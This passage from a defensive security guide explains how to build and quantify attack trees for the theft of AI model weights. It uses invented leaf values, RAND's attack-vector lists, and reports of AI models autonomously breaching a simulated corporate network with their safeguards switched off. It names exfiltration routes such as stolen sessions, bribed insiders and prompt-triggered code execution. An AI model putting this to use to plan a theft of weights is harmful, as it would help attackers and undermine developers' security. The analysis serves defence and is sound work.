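The condition after a2 doesn't guarantee the condition before x. If the machines that can read the weights have no outside connection, the attacker needs a step that {a1, a2, x} leaves out. The invented developer's machines do have one, so the three steps are enough in this example. Lallie and colleagues distinguish three kinds of precondition: the state of the target, whether the attacker can reach it, and what the attacker is capable of. They find that diagrams show the last two less often, and the precondition missing here is of the second kind.

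Software can run this check if somebody supplies a model of the system. *Deciding the Non-Emptiness of Attack Trees*, by Audinot, Pinchinat and colleagues, asks whether any attack in a tree can happen. It requires each step in an ordered AND to start in the state where the previous one ended. The problem is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on every large tree, but it becomes tractable if the tree has no plain AND nodes. The paper says the system is safe if no attack in the tree is possible, but that is true only if the tree includes every attack and the model is accurate.

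Timing can also make a sequence of steps fail. Mantel and Probst mention a system that replaces its keys, which makes a stolen key useless before the attacker gets to use it. An employee session that expires before the attacker reaches a2 has the same effect. Mantel and Probst also show that a definition of success is too loose if it allows any other events between the steps. In their example, a bank robbery consists of entering the bank, drawing a pistol, taking $1 million and leaving. Eva enters and leaves, draws her pistol and puts it away, then goes back in, takes out a $1 million loan and leaves with the money. The loose definition counts this as a robbery because all four steps occur in the right order. Anyone comparing a tree with old logs could similarly mistake harmless events for an attack.

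Branches of unequal depth are easy to see, as when the server route has a dozen leaves and the insider route is a stub marked "bribe somebody". Often the people drawing the tree have refined only the parts they know. Audinot and colleagues note that the experts who draw trees may not know every technical, social and physical side of a system, so somebody from personnel or site security should review the stubs. Unequal depth is sometimes correct, because some attacks take fewer steps. But the analyst shouldn't compare routes by counting leaves. {c1, x} has one fewer leaf than {a1, a2, x}, yet recruiting an insider could take far longer than stealing a session.

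### Checking the leaves against RAND's lists

Checking each node in turn won't reveal a branch that nobody thought of. To find one, the analyst can go through RAND's lists of attack vectors. The 2024 list covers weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 list covers research know-how, with 44 entries in the same nine categories.

| Category | 2024 | 2026 | Leaves of the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
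| Running unauthorised code | 4 | 3 | b1 |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | 3 | a1, a2 |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | 2 | none |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | 2 | none |
| AI-specific | 5 | 5 | none |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | 9 | none |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | 9 | y |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 | none |
| Human intelligence | 5 | 7 | c1 |

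The newer list doesn't replace the older one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe 38 of their vectors as inherited from the 2024 report, but only 30 names appear in both tables. The eight names missing from the newer table include deliberate backdoors in access-control products, password cracking and model distillation. Some of the eight may be covered by broader headings. Another 14 names appear only in the 2026 table, including "removal of devices and storage", the closest match for y. An analyst who uses both lists has 52 names to check.

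Some of the additions matter less for weights. A thief can't copy terabytes by looking over an engineer's shoulder, but might see a password that way and use it for a1.

For each entry, the analyst should record whether it matches a leaf, offers another way to carry out a leaf, needs a new leaf or falls outside the scope. Prompt-triggered code execution and malicious code in software that the developer installs are both other ways to achieve b1. RAND's experts gave eight of the 2024 vectors the lowest feasibility score for OC1 to OC3 but a higher one for OC4 or OC5. If the tree only goes up to OC3, the analyst can mark these eight as outside the scope.

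Checking in the other direction shows that some leaves have no match in the lists. Neither list has an entry for sending a file out over an ordinary network connection, although three of the four minimal attacks depend on it. RAND's vectors are mostly ways of getting in, so a team that built its tree only from them could easily leave out x.

Both reports warn that their lists are incomplete, so passing the check doesn't prove that a tree is complete. The running example fails the check because it has no leaf for RAND's entry on additional, less secure copies, even though the scope for the invented model included evaluators' machines and staff laptops. The example omits the branches for those copies to keep the calculations short.

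## Putting cost, skill and detection estimates on the steps

The minimal attacks show which steps a thief has to complete, but not whether the thief can afford them or how likely they are to work. Analysts add this information by attaching attributes to the leaves, and the running example uses four.

| Attribute | What it measures | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | What the attacker spends on one attempt, including tools, wages and bribes | Thousands of dollars |
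| Skill | The least expertise that the step requires | 1 (almost none) to 5 (rare even among specialists) |
| Success | The chance that one attempt works if nobody interferes and the earlier steps have worked | 0 to 1 |
| Going unnoticed | The chance that no defender notices the attempt in time to stop the copy from leaving | 0 to 1 |

The skill scale only ranks steps, so a 4 is harder than a 2 but not necessarily twice as hard. It is separate from RAND's OC classes.

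Suppose the fictional developer's analysts agreed on these values in mid-2026, with an OC3 attacker in mind:

| Leaf | Cost | Skill | Success | Unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1: take over an employee's session | 20 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| a2: reach a role that can read the weights | 30 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| b1: run code on a serving machine | 400 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| b2: read the decrypted weights there | 100 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
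| c1: recruit an insider with read access | 500 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| x: send the copy out over the network | 50 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| y: carry the copy out on a storage device | 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

All of these numbers are invented. If they were right, an OC2 attacker with $10,000 couldn't afford any of the four attacks, because each contains a leaf that alone costs at least $20,000.

### Where the numbers can come from

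The most direct way to estimate the values for a leaf is to have someone attempt that step. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes a red team assessment as a test of how well an organisation detects and responds to a realistic attack. The results can supply estimates of how likely the step is to succeed and to go unnoticed, and the team's timesheets give some idea of its cost.

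The results depend heavily on the defender, however. *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how CISA attacked two organisations at the same time with similar methods and eventually took over the central account system of both. The first organisation noticed nothing, because thousands of false alarms hid the real alerts. The second isolated the affected workstations within 2 to 20 minutes. A detection probability estimated from one company's exercise may therefore be badly wrong for another.

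At the second organisation, the exercise continued only because staff agreed to run the attackers' software on a chosen machine. The later steps then worked, which is evidence only about what an attacker can do once inside. An analyst who recorded the whole exercise as a success would overrate the attacker.

A handful of attempts also gives only a rough estimate. If a red team took over an employee's session in three of five attempts, the estimate would be 0.6, as for a1, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.15 to 0.95.

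Incident records cover real attackers, including those who bribe and extort. But they rarely include failed attempts, so they can't show how often attacks succeed. They are even less useful for estimating detection, since somebody eventually noticed every incident on record. RAND warns that most advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public.

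Prices can help estimate the cost of a step. RAND gives the example that buying or developing a way to run code remotely through the Chrome browser might cost $500,000, and an analyst might use a figure like this for b1. That would be too high for a state, which builds such tools once and uses them many times. A $400,000 tool used against ten targets costs an average of $40,000 per target, and the eleventh use costs even less. A price can also underestimate the cost of a step. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives full remote control of a device, but the attacker still has to get it plugged in.

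For leaves without such data, analysts have to ask experts. One structured way to do this is the Cyber Table Top, which the US Department of War's *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) describes as a wargame-like exercise for exploring how cyberattacks would affect a system's mission. The structure makes it easier to see how the experts reached their answers, but the answers can still be wrong. *Quantified security is a weak hypothesis* (2009), a survey of work from 1981 to 2008, found that the validity of most methods for measuring security was still unclear. Few researchers had compared their methods with real data, and many had borrowed assumptions from other fields, such as reliability theory, where failures don't adapt to precautions as attackers do.

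### RAND's feasibility table

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* includes a table of expert judgements that gives each of its 38 attack vectors a score from 1 to 5 for each attacker class. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, 2 means 20–40%, 3 means 40–60%, 4 means 60–80% and 5 means more than 80%. These rows are the closest to leaves of the running example:

| RAND vector | Leaf | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
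|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | a1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding illegitimate access | a2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | b1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Prompt-triggered code execution | b1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Bribes and cooperation | c1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A zero-day is a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about or hasn't fixed yet. The table has no close match for b2, x or y.

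RAND asked its experts for scores, showed them the tentative results and invited corrections, then brought them together in workshops. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Some answered in words or ranges, so the published scores are a rough "center of mass" of opinion, not an average. RAND disregarded opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker couldn't do something it had already done several times.

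The experts estimated the chance that a single operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if other steps remained. The score also covers whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker can exploit it and whether the attacker would be willing to try.

Copying the scores into a tree is therefore unsafe. RAND gives an OC3 attacker a 60–80% chance of success with a zero-day or a bribe, while the running example gives b1 and c1 a probability of only 0.2. The gap makes sense if the fictional developer is much better protected than an SL1 company. A real developer that claimed such a low value should be able to name the controls that justify it.

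RAND's score for a vector includes the attacker's ability to carry out any attacks that have to come first, but a leaf's success value assumes that the earlier steps have already worked. An analyst who multiplies RAND's scores along a route therefore counts the early obstacles twice and makes the theft look too unlikely. The OC3 column has the opposite problem, making theft look too likely, because each score describes whichever member of the class is best at that attack. One row may describe an insider and the next a crime syndicate, and a route that needs the strengths of both may be beyond either of them.

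The table also doesn't show how much the experts disagreed. Their answers varied little on digital attacks but widely on physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. The score used for c1 is therefore less certain than the one used for a1, although both look equally precise. Most experts agreed that nobody really knew the answers for the AI-specific vectors.

RAND doesn't give the cost of each vector or its chance of going unnoticed, so the developer has to find those values elsewhere. Each score also applies to a single operation, and RAND says the leading cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If one operation has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five independent operations succeeds is 83%.

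### Common mistakes with leaf values

A single figure can hide two different situations. Running code on a serving machine might cost a few thousand dollars if somebody has left a known flaw unpatched, and $500,000 if the attacker has to find a new one, so an average would describe neither case. Analysts can record a low, a central and a high value for each leaf, but here splitting b1 into one leaf for each case would be better.

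Estimates can also go wrong when the chances of two steps depend on each other. Suppose the analysts estimated a2 at 0.5 for the average employee's session, without considering which sessions an attacker is likely to capture. If a1 and a2 were independent, the chance that both work would be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If they aren't, it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. It would be low if the easiest sessions to steal belong to people with few permissions, and high if they belong to administrators. Analysts can avoid this error by estimating the chance of a2 given that a1 has worked. The chance of x may still depend on the attacker, because an insider who knows the network may find it easier to send out a copy than an intruder would. The running example ignores that difference.

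The chances of detecting different steps can also depend on each other. At the first organisation in CISA's exercise, the same flood of false alarms could hide every step, so an attacker who escaped detection at one step would probably escape it at later ones.

Attackers can also retry. Let *s* be the chance of success per attempt and *u* the chance of going unnoticed, and suppose that being noticed once ends the campaign. The chance of succeeding unnoticed within *n* attempts is

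*su*(1 − *r*ⁿ) / (1 − *r*), where *r* = (1 − *s*)*u*

For b1, *s* is 0.2 and *u* is 0.6. The chance of success is 12% with one attempt, 22% with five, and only 23% with unlimited attempts. Leaving out detection would raise the figure for five attempts to 67%. Good monitoring is therefore especially valuable against patient attackers, if somebody acts on the alerts. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and ignores money. At $400,000 per attempt, an OC3 attacker with $1 million could afford only two, unless the tools from the first could be reused.

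Attackers also change their plans. CISA's team read the first organisation's security email to check whether anyone had noticed them. A real intruder who did the same could slow down, switch routes or hurry to finish, so the leaf values can change during an attack.

Finally, detection prevents a theft only if it comes early enough for someone to stop the transfer. At 100 megabits per second, an attacker sends 15 gigabytes in 20 minutes, which is under 1% of the invented model's 2 terabytes and 12% of the copy that is 16 times smaller. A team that reacted within 20 minutes would stop both transfers, but a slower team could lose the smaller copy and still record the theft as detected. The 0.3 for x therefore has to be the probability that the transfer finishes before anyone notices and intervenes.

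### A test that made older estimates obsolete

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published results that should change some of these values. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models attacked the institute's hardest simulated company network without human help. The institute had not planted a way in. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

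| Model | Successful runs | Median cost | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | $429 | 42.6 hours |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 | 15.4 hours |

GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only in July. The newer models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier simulated networks. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

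The test conditions limit what an analyst can conclude from it. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automated defences, but no security team was watching or responding. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though it did not give them login credentials. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no internet access, cloud systems or real users. All twelve runs were against this same network, and twelve successes out of twelve are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

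For the running example, the result bears on some leaves and not on others:

| Leaf | What the test should change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| a2 | Lower cost and skill, higher success | The models also started inside and worked their way to better access |
| b1 | Lower cost and skill, and higher success for an attacker already inside | The models found their own routes, but did not have to break in from outside |
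| b2 | Wider ranges | A company's office network may differ a lot from a model-serving machine |
| a1 | Nothing | There were no real users to deceive |
| x | Nothing | There was no internet connection to send a file through |
| c1, y | Nothing | The test involved no bribery and no physical devices |

The estimated chance of going undetected should stay the same on every leaf, because the tests had no defenders who could have noticed an attack. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) say in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that relevant tests now probably need active defenders. Such tests are much more expensive, and their results depend on how good the defenders are.

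The change to a2 should be smaller if the role that can read the weights belongs to a cloud account, since the test included no cloud systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which used real software and hardware, provides further evidence for b1. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any in the top "Elite" group. A low value for b1 might still be reasonable if the serving machine has very few weaknesses.

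None of this gives exact replacement values, so the running example keeps its mid-2026 figures. Replacing a2's $30,000 with $168 would be a mistake, because the $168 covers only running the model. A real attacker would also have to get into the network, stay hidden and get hold of a model without safeguards.

The AISI test also affects RAND's table, most of all the rows for zero-days and expanding illegitimate access. RAND put an asterisk on seven vectors, including social engineering and everything AI-specific, because the nature of the attack could change very rapidly, but it marked neither of these rows. Their low scores for OC1 and OC2 now look the most doubtful, because even an amateur's $1,000 would pay for five median runs. OC4 and OC5 already score 5 in both rows, so the test changes little for a developer mainly worried about states.

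How far the amateur scores should rise depends on who can use such a model with its safeguards off. According to Thesis9, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users. Open-weight models are harder to restrict. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI found these models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months. AISI cautioned that this gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps. If they do, the safeguards will stop being an obstacle well within the 12 months that the example's root goal covers.

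Forecasts of this progress have also gone out of date quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes AISI's estimates of the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete reliably, measured by the time a human expert would need. In November 2025 AISI thought this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Over 12 months, the length would grow about 2.8 times at the first rate and about 5.9 times at the second. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that, after the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. For an attack tree, that means dating every value and, for leaves such as a2 and b1, adding a forecast for the end of the period.

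## Calculating the cheapest, likeliest and least noticed attacks

Once every leaf has values, an analyst can calculate what each attack would cost the thief and how likely it is to work or go unnoticed. As in Schneier's example of the safe, the analyst works up from the leaves, and the rule for combining the children's values depends on which of these they are calculating.

| Question | At an AND node | At an OR node |
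|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Add | Take the minimum |
| What is the lowest skill that is enough? | Take the maximum | Take the minimum |
| How likely is the most promising attack to work? | Multiply | Take the maximum |
| How likely is the quietest attack to go unnoticed? | Multiply | Take the maximum |
| If the attacker tries every leaf, how likely is it that at least one attack works? | Multiply | 1 minus the product of the children's chances of failure |

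At an AND node the attacker pays for every step and needs enough skill for the hardest one. At an OR node the attacker picks the best option, except in the last row, where the attacker tries all of them. The success values can be multiplied because each one assumes that the earlier steps worked. The running example also treats detection at each step as independent.

In the running example, the insider can get the copy out over the network for $50,000 or on a storage device for $10,000. That OR node takes the lower cost, $10,000, which brings the insider route to $510,000. The account route costs $100,000 and the server route $550,000. The root takes the minimum, $100,000.

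There are only four minimal attacks, so listing them all is just as easy. The last column shows the chance of success multiplied by the chance of going unnoticed.

| Minimal attack | Cost ($ thousand) | Skill | Success | Unnoticed | Succeeds unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a1, a2, x}: stolen session, network | 100 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.168 | 0.020 |
| {b1, b2, x}: serving machine, network | 550 | 4 | 0.04 | 0.126 | 0.005 |
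| {c1, x}: insider, network | 550 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.24 | 0.019 |
| {c1, y}: insider, storage device | 510 | 3 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.048 |

The stolen session is the cheapest attack and the most likely to work if nobody interferes, but the insider with a storage device is more than twice as likely to succeed unnoticed. An attacker needs a skill level of at least 3, which is enough for every route except the server.

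### The attacker's Pareto front

A thief who cares about both money and secrecy has no single best attack. The Pareto front lists the attacks that no other attack beats on one measure without being worse on the other. Here it contains the stolen session, which costs 100 and has a 0.168 chance of going unnoticed, and the insider with a storage device, which costs 510 and has a 0.48 chance. The insider who uses the network pays more than the one with the storage device and is more likely to be noticed, so that attack is not on the front. The server route costs more than either attack on the front and is more likely to be noticed.

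The front also shows that raising a thief's budget above $100,000 doesn't help until it reaches $510,000, which is enough to recruit an insider. Between those amounts, the thief can afford only the stolen session.

Software can build the front from the leaves up by keeping a short list of options at each node instead of a single value. At an AND node, it combines every option of one child with every option of the others, and at an OR node, it merges the lists. It then deletes any option that another beats. In the running example, it deletes x straight away at the insider's OR node because y is both cheaper and quieter there.

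### Why one algorithm serves many attributes

Choosing the best option at each node saves a lot of work on a larger tree. If a goal requires ten sub-goals and each has three alternative leaves, there are 59,049 minimal attacks but only 30 leaves.

In 2005, Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out when this shortcut gives the same answer as listing every attack. They describe an attribute by a set of possible values, an operation for OR nodes (written ∇) and an operation for AND nodes (written △). Neither operation may depend on the order or grouping of the children, and △ must distribute over ∇:

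*p* △ (*q* ∇ *r*) = (*p* △ *q*) ∇ (*p* △ *r*)

For cost, △ is addition and ∇ is the minimum. On the insider route, 500 + min(50, 10) and min(500 + 50, 500 + 10) both equal 510, so the analyst can pick the cheaper exit before or after adding the bribe. Mathematicians call such a structure a semiring. A program written for semirings can switch from cost to skill just by replacing addition with the maximum. According to *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025), most research on attack-tree metrics still follows this approach.

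Some useful questions don't fit this method. Mauw and Oostdijk's counterexample is the cost of defending against every attack, where the defender blocks the cheapest step of each attack and the costs are added together. Suppose blocking c1, x and y costs 3, 2 and 2 units. Working up the insider route gives min(3, 2 + 2) = 3, but the list of attacks gives 2 for {c1, x} plus 2 for {c1, y}, or 4.

The chance that at least one attack works doesn't fit either (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022, *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis*). It depends on every successful combination of leaves, including non-minimal ones. The rule in the last row of the first table still gives the right answer if the leaves are independent and none appears twice.

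### What repeated leaves do to the results

In the running example, x appears three times. If the attacker tries every leaf, the simple rules give the account route a 0.12 chance of success, the server route 0.04 and the insider route 0.2 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.14. At the root, the result is

1 − 0.88 × 0.96 × 0.86 ≈ 0.273

This is too high because it treats x as three separate attempts, when the single gateway means that x works for all three routes or for none. The remedy is to work out the two cases separately:

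- If x works (chance 0.4), the thief needs only a1 and a2, or b1 and b2, or c1. The chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.496.
- If x fails (chance 0.6), only {c1, y} is left, and the chance is 0.1.

The exact answer is 0.4 × 0.496 + 0.6 × 0.1 ≈ 0.258. Combining the four minimal attacks as if they were independent gives 0.301, a worse estimate than the simple rules give, because that method also counts c1 twice.

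The exact figure needs careful reading too. Trying all seven leaves costs $1.11 million, which is more than an OC3 attacker's $1 million.

Repeated steps in a tree can also make an attack look less likely than it is. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues use a small tree in which the attacker needs (a or b) and also (b or c), so b alone is enough. With their probabilities of 0.1 for a, 0.05 for b and 0.6 for c, the simple rules give about 0.090, but the exact chance that some attack works is 0.107.

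The same tree shows how repeated leaves can distort cost. If a costs 3, b costs 2 and c costs 4, the simple calculation counts b twice and gives 4, although the attacker needs to pay only 2. This can happen only if two copies of a leaf meet at an AND node, because otherwise no minimal attack would count the leaf twice. In the running example, the copies of x meet at OR nodes, so the $100,000 figure is correct. When repeats distort the lowest cost, they always make it too high, which is the dangerous kind of error for a defender.

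When an attack uses the same step twice, whether to count its cost once or twice depends on whether the attacker can reuse the result. *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics* (Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2025) describes an intruder who has to pass a turnstile and then a door. A forged badge costs $100 and works on both. The intruder could instead distract the guard at the turnstile for $30 and follow an employee through the door for $80. Adding the cheapest option at each barrier gives $110, but an intruder who reuses one badge pays $100. If each barrier needed its own forged badge, $110 would be correct.

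The equivalent for weights might be a stolen administrator account that can both copy the encrypted file and fetch the key. If the developer gives those two jobs to separate accounts, the thief has to pay to steal both accounts.

Skill doesn't have this problem, because the maximum of 3 and 3 is still 3. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that the simple calculation stays correct with repeated leaves if combining a value with itself leaves it unchanged and adding steps to an attack never makes the attack count as better. Lowest skill meets both conditions, but the skill needed for the hardest minimal attack fails the second. For example, if the attacker needs either a alone or a and b together, the only minimal attack is {a}, but the simple calculation still includes b.

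### Binary decision diagrams

Handling each repeated leaf by hand soon becomes tedious. A binary decision diagram automates the work by turning the tree into a series of yes-or-no questions about single leaves. If two branches reach the same remaining question, they share it, so the software answers it only once. The running example needs eight questions:

| Question | If yes | If no | Chance of theft from here | Lowest remaining cost ($ thousand) |
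|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. x? | Go to 2 | Go to 7 | 0.258 | 100 |
| 2. c1? | Theft | Go to 3 | 0.496 | 50 |
| 3. a1? | Go to 4 | Go to 5 | 0.37 | 50 |
| 4. a2? | Theft | Go to 5 | 0.55 | 30 |
| 5. b1? | Go to 6 | No theft | 0.1 | 500 |
| 6. b2? | Theft | No theft | 0.5 | 100 |
| 7. c1? | Go to 8 | No theft | 0.1 | 510 |
| 8. y? | Theft | No theft | 0.5 | 10 |

The software fills in the last two columns from the bottom. For the chance of theft, the question is whether the leaf works, and the value is

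*s* × (value if yes) + (1 − *s*) × (value if no)

where *s* is the leaf's chance of success. "Theft" counts as 1 and "no theft" as 0. Question 4, for instance, gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55.

To calculate cost, each node represents whether the attacker carries out a particular leaf. The node's value is either the value of its "no" branch or the value of its "yes" branch plus the leaf's cost, whichever is smaller. The "theft" endpoint has a value of 0 and the "no theft" endpoint has a value of infinity. Each leaf appears at most once on any path, so the calculation can't count its cost twice.

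The diagram can also rank attacks. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Budde and Stoelinga, 2021) treats each leaf's cost as the length of its "yes" arrow and finds the shortest paths to "theft" with a standard route-finding algorithm. In the running example, the two cheapest attacks cost 100 and 510. A developer needs both figures to see how much blocking the cheapest attack would raise the minimum cost of theft.

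The order of the questions affects the size of the diagram. Finding the best order is a hard problem, but rules of thumb exist. In the worst case, the diagram grows exponentially with the number of leaves, but Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues say that the diagrams are usually compact in practice.

### How hard the calculations get

On a tree with no repeated leaves, the simple calculation for cost, skill or the most likely attack visits each node once, so doubling the size of the tree roughly doubles the work. A Pareto front takes longer to calculate because the list at each node can grow.

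Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that even finding the smallest successful attack is NP-hard when an attack tree has shared leaves. Their proof shows how to turn any logical formula of a standard type into such a tree, so a fast method for all such trees would also quickly determine whether a formula can be true, a problem with no known fast solution.

Much of the difficulty comes from the number of shared leaves. Splitting into cases, as for x, takes two passes over the tree for one shared leaf and 1,024 for ten, which a computer can manage easily, but about a billion for thirty. The software can also solve any part of the tree that shares nothing with the rest and replace it with a single leaf. In the running example, a1 and a2 could become one leaf that costs $50,000 and works 30% of the time.

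It is harder to calculate how much damage an attacker can do with a given budget. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) assigns damage to every node, because an attack that never reaches the root can still do harm. In its factory example, a cyberattack that stops production costs 1 unit and does $200,000 of damage. Forcing a door and bombing the production robot costs 5 units and does $310,000 of damage, while forcing the door alone does $10,000. An attacker with 3 units does the most damage by launching the cyberattack and forcing the door, even though forcing the door does not help stop production.

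They prove that this problem is NP-complete even in its simplest form. It resembles the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items that a bag can hold. On trees without sharing, their own method still cut the running time from several hours to under 0.1 seconds in experiments. For shared structures they used integer programming, a general technique for optimising whole-number choices, but only where every step is certain to succeed. They left open the case with both sharing and uncertain steps.

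An analyst of weight theft may not need cost-damage analysis. If only the root does damage, every successful attack is equally damaging, and the analyst only needs to know whether the cheapest one fits the thief's budget. Cost-damage analysis becomes useful if the developer also wants to count partial losses, such as when an intruder reads the training code but never gets the weights out.

### Ordered steps and attackers who adapt

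If the thief carries out every step, an analyst can treat ordered AND nodes as plain ones for cost, skill and chance, but not for time. *Beyond 2014* (Wideł, Audinot and colleagues, 2019) explains that the minimum time at a plain AND node is the longest of the children's times, because the steps can run in parallel, while at an ordered node it is their sum. If a1 takes 10 days, a2 takes 20 and x takes 2, the ordered route takes 32 days. Treating it as a plain AND would give 20 and understate how long the defender has to notice the thief.

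Trees with both ordered steps and shared leaves are the hardest to analyze, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues left an efficient general method for them as an open problem. The running example is one of these trees, but it has only four sequences, so an analyst can check them all by hand.

Order also matters because attackers see how each step turns out before choosing the next. In the account route, a thief pays for a2 only if a1 worked and for x only if both did. The attack can still cost up to $100,000, but its expected cost is $20,000 + 0.6 × $30,000 + 0.3 × $50,000 = $53,000.

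*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) analyses attackers of this kind. A Markov decision process models a series of choices in which chance partly decides each outcome and later choices can depend on earlier outcomes. The paper's trees combine attack steps with accidental failures. In one example, a system has two components, and disabling either shuts it down. Each component has a 50% chance of being faulty. Attacking a component costs 10 units and works only if it is faulty. An attacker who has to commit in advance spends 20 units to attack both and succeeds 75% of the time. An attacker who can first see which components are faulty has the same chance of success but spends at most 10 units, and 7.5 on average.

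The maximum cost is the relevant measure for a thief with one target and a fixed budget, while the expected cost is better for a group that attacks many companies. Even this example has 256 possible strategies, so Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg uses a binary decision diagram to find the best ones without checking them all.

An adaptive thief in the running example could try both the account route and the insider route and move to the second only if the first failed. This thief never pays more than $610,000 and, if nobody notices, succeeds 23.6% of the time whichever route comes first. An insider tries the storage device before the network. The order changes the other results:

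| Order of routes | Expected cost if nobody notices | Chance of success if being noticed once ends the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen session, then insider | $498,000 | 4.8% |
| Insider, then stolen session | $549,000 | 6.7% |

Starting with the session is cheaper on average but more likely to alert the defender before the thief tries the quieter route. Adding the session at the start gains this thief nothing, because {c1, y} by itself also has a 4.8% chance of succeeding unnoticed. A state that cares more about secrecy than money would probably start with the insider, so a developer shouldn't assume that attackers will try the cheapest route first.

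### Calculating with uncertain values

If each leaf has a low and a high estimate, the simplest way to allow for uncertainty is to calculate the root's value twice, once with all the low estimates and once with all the high ones. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues show that this gives the correct range for any attribute whose value at the root never falls when a leaf's value rises.

If every cost in the running example could be anywhere from half to double its estimate, the cheapest attack would cost between $50,000 and $200,000. The account route would still be the cheapest, because the next cheapest attack would cost at least $255,000. That ranking is much more reliable than the $100,000 estimate.

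Ranges can also make a ranking look more doubtful than it is. Suppose each leaf's chance of going unnoticed could be 0.1 higher or lower. The range for {c1, x} is then 0.14 to 0.36, and the range for {c1, y} is 0.35 to 0.63. The ranges overlap slightly, but {c1, y} is always more likely to go unnoticed, because both attacks include c1 and the lowest value for y (0.5) is above the highest for x (0.4). Before calling two attacks too close to rank, the analyst should remove the leaves they share and compare the rest.

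It also helps to check how far off a value would have to be to change the result. The insider with a storage device, {c1, y}, is on the Pareto front because y has a 0.6 chance of going unnoticed. If better checks at the door cut that chance below 0.3, {c1, x} would join the front, and if they cut it below 0.21, {c1, y} would drop off. So the developer only needs to know that the true figure is well above 0.3, not whether it is 0.5 or 0.7.

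Other methods describe the uncertainty in more detail. *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis* (Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2024) uses fuzzy numbers, which record how plausible each possible value is, and provides an algorithm that calculates the root's fuzzy number from those at the leaves. *How hard can it be?* (2024) presents a query language that lets an analyst assign a range to a leaf within a query, without redrawing the tree. *QuADTool* (2024) describes software that takes inputs with a margin of error and a confidence level, and calculates a bound on the error at the root. On trees of average size, this takes little longer than the ordinary calculation.

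The more leaves a result depends on, the less likely it is that all their values lie within their ranges. If each of the seven leaf values has a 95% chance of being within its range, the chance that all seven are is about 70% if the errors are independent, and it could be as low as 65% if they aren't. If the same experts were too optimistic about every leaf, no method of combining their estimates would reveal it.

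## Choosing controls with minimal cuts and attack-defence trees

Minimal cuts are more useful than the thief's cheapest route for deciding how a developer should spend its money, because closing that route may just send the thief down the next cheapest. Each minimal cut contains at least one leaf from every minimal attack, which makes it a hitting set in mathematical terms.

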